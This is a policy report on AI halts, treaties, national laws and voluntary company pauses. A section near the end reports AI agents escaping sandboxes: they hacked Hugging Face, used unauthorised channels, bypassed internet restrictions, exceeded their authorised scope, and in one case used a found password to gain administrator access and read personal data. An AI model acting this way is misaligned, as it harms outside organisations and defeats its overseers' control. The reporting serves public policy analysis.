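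Adding inspections to a treaty later can be difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies could make the same objection. This is a good reason to agree on inspections before signing, even if that delays the treaty.

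### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four cases. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from the sun's ultraviolet rays. These chemicals include chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol.

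Countries that signed the Montreal Protocol at first promised only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They tightened the rules as evidence and substitutes improved, eventually requiring rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, much as MIRI proposes to restrict trade in chips. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

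Violations of the Montreal Protocol could be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the treaty, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. This kind of monitoring would not detect a secret AI training run, which releases nothing that a distant station could identify.

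DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it promised to stop if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it spent years opposing new rules and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. In September 1986 it announced its support for international limits. It still wanted to make CFCs, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

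The scientific panel's report is the best explanation for that last step, which came only nine days later. It cannot explain DuPont's earlier change of position on limits, in 1986, when scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole.

In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that regulation let DuPont replace cheap CFCs with more profitable products. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so the company could afford the change. But in 1986 DuPont had no substitutes ready for most uses. It said they might take about five years if regulation created a market for them. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson doubts that a breakthrough in substitutes caused the change.

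The threat of regulation probably explains more. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit had since forced its environmental agency to decide by late 1987 whether to go further. DuPont therefore faced American rules that might not bind its European competitors, but a treaty would bind them too. A treaty would also make substitutes worth developing, because nobody could undercut them with cheap CFCs. Regulation seems to have made DuPont accept limits and look for substitutes, and the science then persuaded it to stop making CFCs completely.

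AI companies might likewise prefer a treaty if they expected strict national laws that spared their foreign rivals. But DuPont could go on selling coolants made from other chemicals. OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling today's models, but nobody has a safe product that would replace the profits investors expect from superintelligence. Far more money is also at stake in AI. Scher compares a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. Those figures measure different things, but he still puts the difference between the two industries at roughly a factor of 30.

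### Rivals who joined forces

MIRI thinks the best comparison is with rivals who formed military coalitions against a common enemy. It gives seven examples, from Athens and Sparta fighting Persia to the United States and Iran fighting the Islamic State in Iraq. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it in 1941. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that the United States and China should cooperate in the same way if they come to see superintelligence as at least as great a threat as the Nazis.

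Unlike the treaties, the comparison with the Second World War explains why a government might accept enormous costs and work with a country it distrusts. At its peak, the war cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost much less.

But in each of these cases the enemy was a hostile army, whereas superintelligence would probably come from the countries that would have to join forces against it. MIRI accepts that critics could call the threat unclear, internal or impossible to defeat, and expects the threat to become clearer with time. A government can also hope to profit from a threat instead of resisting it. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and fought him only after Germany attacked.

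The coalitions were also short-lived. By MIRI's dates, three of the seven lasted about two years and none lasted more than ten, while a halt might have to last for decades. MIRI concedes that coalitions end when the threat does, but notes that members can plan ahead, as the Allies did by designing the post-war financial system during the war. The wartime alliance is still an awkward example, because its two strongest members failed to agree on the Baruch Plan little more than a year after Germany's surrender.

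### Where the comparisons fail

In the table, "easier" means that the point made a treaty easier to agree or enforce than an AI treaty would be, and "harder" means the opposite. The scores are rough judgements.

| Point of comparison | AI in 2026 | Baruch Plan | Nuclear treaties | Biological weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Large data centres are visible, small ones are not | Similar | Easier | Harder | Easier |
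| Commercial value | Enormous | Easier | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| Available substitutes | Existing models and specialised AI | Similar | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| Demonstrated harm | Accidents, but no catastrophe | Easier | Easier | Easier | Easier |
| Number of capable actors | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Similar | Harder | Harder | Harder |

These comparisons make a halt look easier than it would be, mainly because none of the four agreements required a major industry to give up the product its future depended on. People had also seen the harm that bombs and diseases do, and scientists had measured the hole in the ozone layer, whereas the case for halting superintelligence rests largely on a forecast of harm.

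In other ways, the comparisons overstate how hard a halt would be. Many more countries could make germ weapons or CFCs than can make advanced AI chips. A government would also have less reason to cheat than Stalin did if it expected superintelligence to kill its owner too, but neither Trump nor Xi has said he expects this.

If MIRI is right about the danger, a halt would also have to work better than any of these treaties, because even one failure would be too many. The NPT is widely considered a success although four more countries now have nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol survived illegal production in China. If the danger is smaller, a treaty that failed as often as the NPT could still be worth having.

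## Can national laws stop the companies without a treaty?

A law can make AI companies disclose what they are doing, make them submit to tests or audits, let an authority block a model, or forbid the work outright. Only the last two could stop a training run, and a power to block could do so only if it applied before the model was finished. None of the main American or European laws passed by December 2026 forbids the work or lets an authority block a model that early.

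### What existing laws require

California (SB 53), New York and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws aimed at frontier AI companies. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the largest must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who warn of such risks. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is very little for a company that spends billions on chips.

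New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators first passed a stronger version, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that rule away before the act became law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar rule. He signed more bills on the industry in 2026, but most won't take effect until 2028, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*.

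The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. If OpenAI trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it in Europe, the Commission could do nothing about it.

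The US government relies on the companies to cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's demands grew during 2026. In June he wanted the government to require testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a federal law, two of which would let officials stop a training run.

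Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains all five proposals. The first would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. The second would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. The third would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

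The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve its successors. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could still use the model for safety work, and human researchers would have time to study it.

How much this would slow a company depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose a company needs 150 days to build its next model with help from its old one, or 100 days with help from its new one. With a 60-day wait, it does 40% of the work at the slower speed and finishes the rest in another 60 days, so the next model arrives on day 120 instead of day 100. With a 90-day wait, it arrives on day 130. If the work would take 500 days with the old model, the 90-day wait would delay the next model by 72 days. The rule would therefore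 have more effect as AI took over more of the research, but it could never delay one generation by more than the length of the wait.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the total effect with a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland calls his assumption about coverage generous. Amodei would apply the rule only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might try to avoid it by improving its models in small steps. An agency would have had to decide, for example, which of Google's four autumn models counted.

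The fifth principle would let an agency block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but gives no figures for the levels. Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power in advance, but they may not learn what a model can do until the company has trained it. Better algorithms would gradually weaken such a cap, though, as they would MIRI's training limit.

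Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies that obey it liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small.

### Too weak, or written for the incumbents?

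Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waits are too short. "Nothing he proposes would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating", he said (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Lifland's figures support him on the waits. But his criticism seems too strong when applied to the power to block training, because an agency willing to use that power could stop progress entirely.

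The harder question is whether an agency would use it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so regulators who judge models one at a time are bound to fail. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". The regulator would also depend on the companies for expertise and evidence. METR, an independent group that evaluates models, reported that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company was using its own AI. According to Diario TI, Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. A legal right to see such evidence would help evaluators.

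Critics of regulation such as Le Pogam, the start-up founder, fear capture too, but they worry that the leading companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. Amodei answers that the law would apply only to companies at the frontier. This would protect most start-ups, but one trying to reach the frontier would face the full cost of compliance when it got there. The objection matters less to people who want a halt, because they would welcome fewer companies in the race.

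Anthropic's lobbying gives more cause for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of the essay but points out that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block only models that threatened imminent catastrophe. According to Bullock, the company's official line seems to be that the draft was a mistake, but he doesn't believe it. As a test, he proposes that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

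### The data-centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the United States, including projects already under way. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it. Among other things, those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and give local communities a veto over each site.

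Many supporters of the bill care more about electricity, water and jobs than about superintelligence. This makes the coalition larger, but meeting the bill's conditions would not necessarily make AI safer. Congress could satisfy most of them and still let companies train any AI they liked, as long as the government approved the finished products.

The moratorium wouldn't stop a training run either. OpenAI trained Astra in data centres that already exist, and it could use them again. The bill would limit how much bigger the next runs could get, which would probably constrain the companies within a year or two, because they have been adding chips so quickly. A new site would count as an AI data centre if it had more than 20 megawatts of capacity and either densely packed or liquid-cooled equipment, or if the owner used it for AI "at scale". At about one megawatt per 1,000 H100s, the rate given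 earlier, a site just below 20 megawatts could hold about 20,000 of them, which could reach MIRI's proposed limit for a training run in a little over a day. The bill doesn't define "at scale", so the courts would have to decide whether such a site qualified.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill Americans "just as easily from a datacenter in another country". They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. He does not name the bill, but his description fits this one, and he says only that his words may plausibly have had some effect. He also points out that the scarce resource is chips rather than land, so if one country refuses to host data centres, Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere.

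The export clause is a serious attempt to solve this problem. It would ban the export of chips, or computers containing them, to any country without comparable laws if the buyer wanted them for large-scale AI. China would be among those countries, according to the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Few countries require everything on Sanders' list, so the clause would probably cut off most of America's allies too, at least at first. That would give them a strong reason to pass similar laws.

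Even so, the clause could not apply to chips that are already abroad or that China makes itself. Foreign companies could keep training models, and China would have more reason to expand its own chip industry. The United States can withhold its technology by law, but it needs another government's agreement to close a data centre in that government's country.

In March, WRTV judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). By November it had not become law, and the House version had 20 Democratic co-sponsors, according to Heffernan (2026) in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece that attacks the bill. Its prospects improved after the midterm elections, and on 17 November leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national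 moratorium* (2026). Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

### A bill that would stop training

The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar introduced in September goes much further. Its pause would cover every AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune one until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their charters, assets and intellectual property.

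Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. This definition would cause trouble because a prosecutor could argue that some of today's models already meet it. The limit in the pause is clearer, but it is ten times higher than MIRI's, and companies could keep improving smaller models.

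| Law or proposal | Main effect | Status in December 2026 | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | Takes effect January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Testing, and power to withdraw models from sale | In force | No |
| Amodei's principles | Testing, waits and power to block | Essay only | Yes, if an agency chose to |
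| Data-centre moratorium | Ban on new sites and upgrades | Not passed | No, but it would limit future runs |
| Superintelligence ban | Ban, and a pause on large models | Not passed | Yes |

By Heffernan's account, the ban had 12 House co-sponsors in November, and neither chamber had held a hearing or vote on it. Some employees of AI companies support it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. He said that on the present course the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

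### The obstacles in Washington

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but they won't have enough votes to pass such a bill alone. They will have 56 Senate seats, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67. In the House, an override takes 290 votes if everyone is present, and CNN projected just over 250 Democratic seats. Trump would almost certainly veto a ban. He told the UN in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

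Even mild bills can fail. In September the Senate took up a bill that would only have made state regulators consider charging data centres for grid upgrades. The House had passed it by 417 votes to 3, but it won only 57 votes in the Senate, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Democrats blocked it because they thought it was too weak and did not want to help a Republican senator win re-election.

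With Congress stuck, the states matter more, and the industry's allies have repeatedly tried to stop them from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed 99 to 1. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Companies say that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow, which is a reasonable argument for one national law, but the 2025 proposal would have removed the state rules without replacing them with national ones. Amodei publicly opposed that proposal, which makes Anthropic's support for the October draft harder to explain.

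Both sides also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that opposes strict state regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI also donated to leading Republican campaign groups, according to American Journal News.

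The Republicans nevertheless lost 44 House seats and nine Senate seats, by that outlet's count on 19 November. Many Democrats had campaigned against data centres, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the view that voters were "unhappy about AI". But a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and these totals can't show how many races were decided by AI or by the industry's spending. That spending did not prevent these losses for the party that opposed regulation, but it may still influence how the winners vote, since many of them will need money for their next campaigns.

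Trump's alternative to a law is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, although Trump called it "morally binding". In his November essay, Amodei welcomes it for recommending steps similar to the embedded evaluators he wants. Congress could learn something useful if the auditors publish their findings. But no official can use the accord to stop a company, and politicians who don't want a law can cite it to argue that one is unnecessary.

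### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute for one?

Supporters of a treaty have good reasons to want national laws first. The United States could not keep a promise to halt unless it had the legal power to stop its own companies, and it would need inspectors and a register of chips to use that power. If the law required companies to report incidents, the government would also have information to share with China through the new hotline. And companies that faced strict rules at home might start lobbying for a treaty that bound their foreign competitors, as DuPont did over CFCs.

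A national pause could also help persuade China to slow down. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Leicht argues against any pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to stop and then have to resume from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed of development as the risks change, but admits that nobody has worked out how to do that. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and to choose a bad method unless somebody prepares a better one.

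Others think national laws are enough, at least for now. The United States has most of the leading companies and far more chips than China, so Congress could slow much of the world's frontier development without other countries' agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably make the risk very small.

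But America's short lead over China limits how much time a domestic slowdown can gain. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, which may be too short for the year or two of safety work he has in mind. He would extend the lead by keeping chips from China, and he supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, more than any likely export control could add. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks a national law is useful only if it leads to a worldwide ban, and that a weak one could do harm by convincing voters that Congress had dealt with the problem.

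## Have AI companies ever stopped on their own, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their own work in 2026, mostly for a few weeks and often after an accident. Neither has stopped trying to build more capable AI. Their leaders argue that a company would achieve little by stopping on its own, because someone else would carry on.

### The replacement argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) bases this argument on the collective-action problem between companies. It adds that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. The same reasoning applies to chief executives, because if one stopped, investors could appoint someone willing to continue.

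Anthropic's early history offers some support. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude, but Amodei held it back for more testing because he did not want to set off a race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. But Anthropic was then a start-up of about 50 people, and the public had never heard of the product it was holding back. A company worth more than a trillion dollars would attract far more attention if it stopped and explained why.

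Some people who fear extinction therefore think a leading company should shut down publicly. If it said it was closing because nobody knew how to keep its product from killing everyone, governments would find it hard to dismiss the warning as marketing. It could put its remaining money into safety research on existing models, which would answer part of Anthropic's objection.

Anthropic could afford to pause for a while. In June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus for its share sale. A special share gives the founders just over half the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force them to resume. But Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If it pays in equal instalments,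 the $132 billion would cover two or three years. It could also keep earning money from its existing models until rivals' newer ones drew its customers away.

No leading AI company has shut down as a warning, so nobody knows how governments would react. An alarmed government might regulate the remaining companies, or it might decide to help them win. If Anthropic shut down, its staff could join competitors. Google has contracts to supply Anthropic with $111 billion of computing, and it could eventually use those chips for its own frontier models. A shutdown would make sense mainly for a company that expected the warning to do more good than its safety work.

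### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In a September 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical post on a software blog. The version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. No work stopped as a result, and Anthropic no longer had a rule that might one day have stopped it.

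The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that every developer whose AI could automate the work of top research teams make a strong case that the AI would not help even state-backed teams cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and published risk reports, but it won't guarantee that level of safety on its own.

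Anthropic's reason was the replacement argument, but it admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition forced it to choose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. That is fair, but it also shows that a voluntary promise to pause gives little assurance once keeping it looks bad for business. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* had pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic alone judged whether it was following its policy and faced no outside penalty for breaking it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by then the company had weakened a promise to define its next danger level before releasing a model at the current one.

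### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

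OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For two weeks it stopped the training that prepared its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. Customers could still use its existing models, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause did not keep its best model off the market for long. METR had examined the break-in, but that did not verify that the training had stopped.

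The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and stopped running them with access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

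In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI mentioned "a real competitive cost" but did not give a figure for it or say how long the pause had lasted. The company had stronger models on the way by then. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a chart OpenAI published on 22 November included GPT-6.2 and a further internal model.

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. Reuters added that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra but gave up a major launch just before its developer conference. Outsiders could see that the new model was not released, but they had to rely on the company and its sources for the reason. Businesses also don't want an agent that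 exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to shelve it.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. The delay was the longest either company reported in 2026, but it applied to a release and did not stop Anthropic from training other models.

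Anthropic had accidents too. In one set of security tests, a mistake left four models connected to the internet, and they got into outside computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic notified everyone affected, suspended some of its security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

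That headline refers to Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training from November to January. The run had not begun, so Anthropic postponed it rather than halting it. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of specialists to security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

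Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors is even narrower. The company exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

### Was the delay cheap, and could anyone check it?

Tech Trenches argues that the postponement did Anthropic little harm and that nobody outside the company can verify it. Anthropic did keep releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares also rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

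The share price is poor evidence, though. Investors could read about the delay from 26 October, when Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus, and funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that same day. Revenue gives a better idea of what was at stake. By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If that growth continued and all of it depended on the next model, a six-week delay would leave revenue about 16% lower than it would have been. The real loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic is still improving and selling its other models, but even a quarter of that loss would be more than half a billion dollars every three months.

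The prospectus gives a stronger reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause for long. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic's business depends on AI that improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes from it that the company will not slow down much unless the whole industry does.

The critics are mostly right about verification. Only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start, and it alone will decide when its security is good enough. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so they left before the planned start. There are two partial safeguards. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could check the training date and the 14-day wait if the company let them.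 But Amodei did not promise in his essay that anyone would check, or that Anthropic would publish a record.

### What made them pause?

| Step | Trigger | Length | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Fear of misuse | February to June | Whether it was on general sale |
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, longer for one run | The break-in, through METR |
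| Anthropic suspends tests and riskier training | Models entered outside systems | Several weeks | The intrusions, by those affected |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents evaded restrictions | Not published | Very little |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor safety tests | No release in October | Whether it went on sale |
| Anthropic delays pre-training | Precaution, mainly against theft | At least six weeks | The statement in the prospectus |

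Accidents are the reason with the most direct evidence. Three of the six steps followed incidents that the companies disclosed, and a fourth followed bad test results. Companies may prefer to give safety as their reason, but they are unlikely to have invented these incidents, because it is embarrassing to admit that their agents hacked other organisations.

The evidence that fear of regulation and public anger has made AI companies stop is indirect. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that an accident at any frontier company could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shows that the company had a commercial reason to avoid accidents, but not that it delayed training for that reason.

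Pressure from inside may also have contributed. On 6 September, two weeks before OpenAI's second pause, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published an essay calling for voluntary slowdowns until companies shared safety standards. At least one senior person, then, probably wanted to slow down before the agent escaped its restrictions. There is no comparable evidence that ordinary employees forced any of these decisions, though many had signed the letter on pacing.

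Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic times its warnings for commercial reasons, because they keep appearing close to product launches and fundraising, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is also weaker evidence than it looks. Between Amodei's essays of 12 September and 30 November, Anthropic launched models on two dates, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Of those 80 days, 69 fell within 11 days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked suspicious too.

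Anthropic gave direct evidence of a different commercial motive when it told investors that it had delayed pre-training to prevent the theft of its weights and intellectual property. Someone could use stolen weights to do harm, but the theft would also give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable asset. A company might well delay a training run to protect that asset even if it did not fear superintelligence.

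### Promises to stop if the others do

Conditional commitments are supposed to answer the replacement argument, because a company cannot fall behind by keeping one. Anthropic has gone furthest in making them. According to Tech Trenches, it pledged in June to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. In its February policy, it also promised to meet its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, kept a section of commitments related to competitors.

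Altman has been less specific. In September he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and he wants common limits. Neither is a promise to stop if named rivals stop. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but that promise also depends on what he believes rather than on what his competitors do.

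No company has yet stopped under such a promise. One difficulty is deciding which rivals must also stop. If the promise depends on every serious developer in the world, a single refusal releases everyone, which is why Tech Trenches called the June pledge one "that never has to be kept". If it depends on only a few, those companies may lose ground to the rest. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as stopping. Anthropic's own delay, for example, allowed smaller-scale research to continue.

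Even companies that wanted to stop could keep going if each waited for proof that the others had stopped first. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date and letting inspectors in beforehand. The embedded evaluators that both Amodei and Altman support might serve as inspectors for a pact between their two companies. But Amodei has called even a pause undesirable, so better inspection would not by itself persuade him to join one.

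### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November Pachocki proposed something between pacing and a conditional pause. Developers would agree on limits that their models must not cross until people could monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text or code. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

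Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%, averaged geometrically. GPT-4 gave it about 40%. OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics once its models' scores fell below 0.8, or 45%. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

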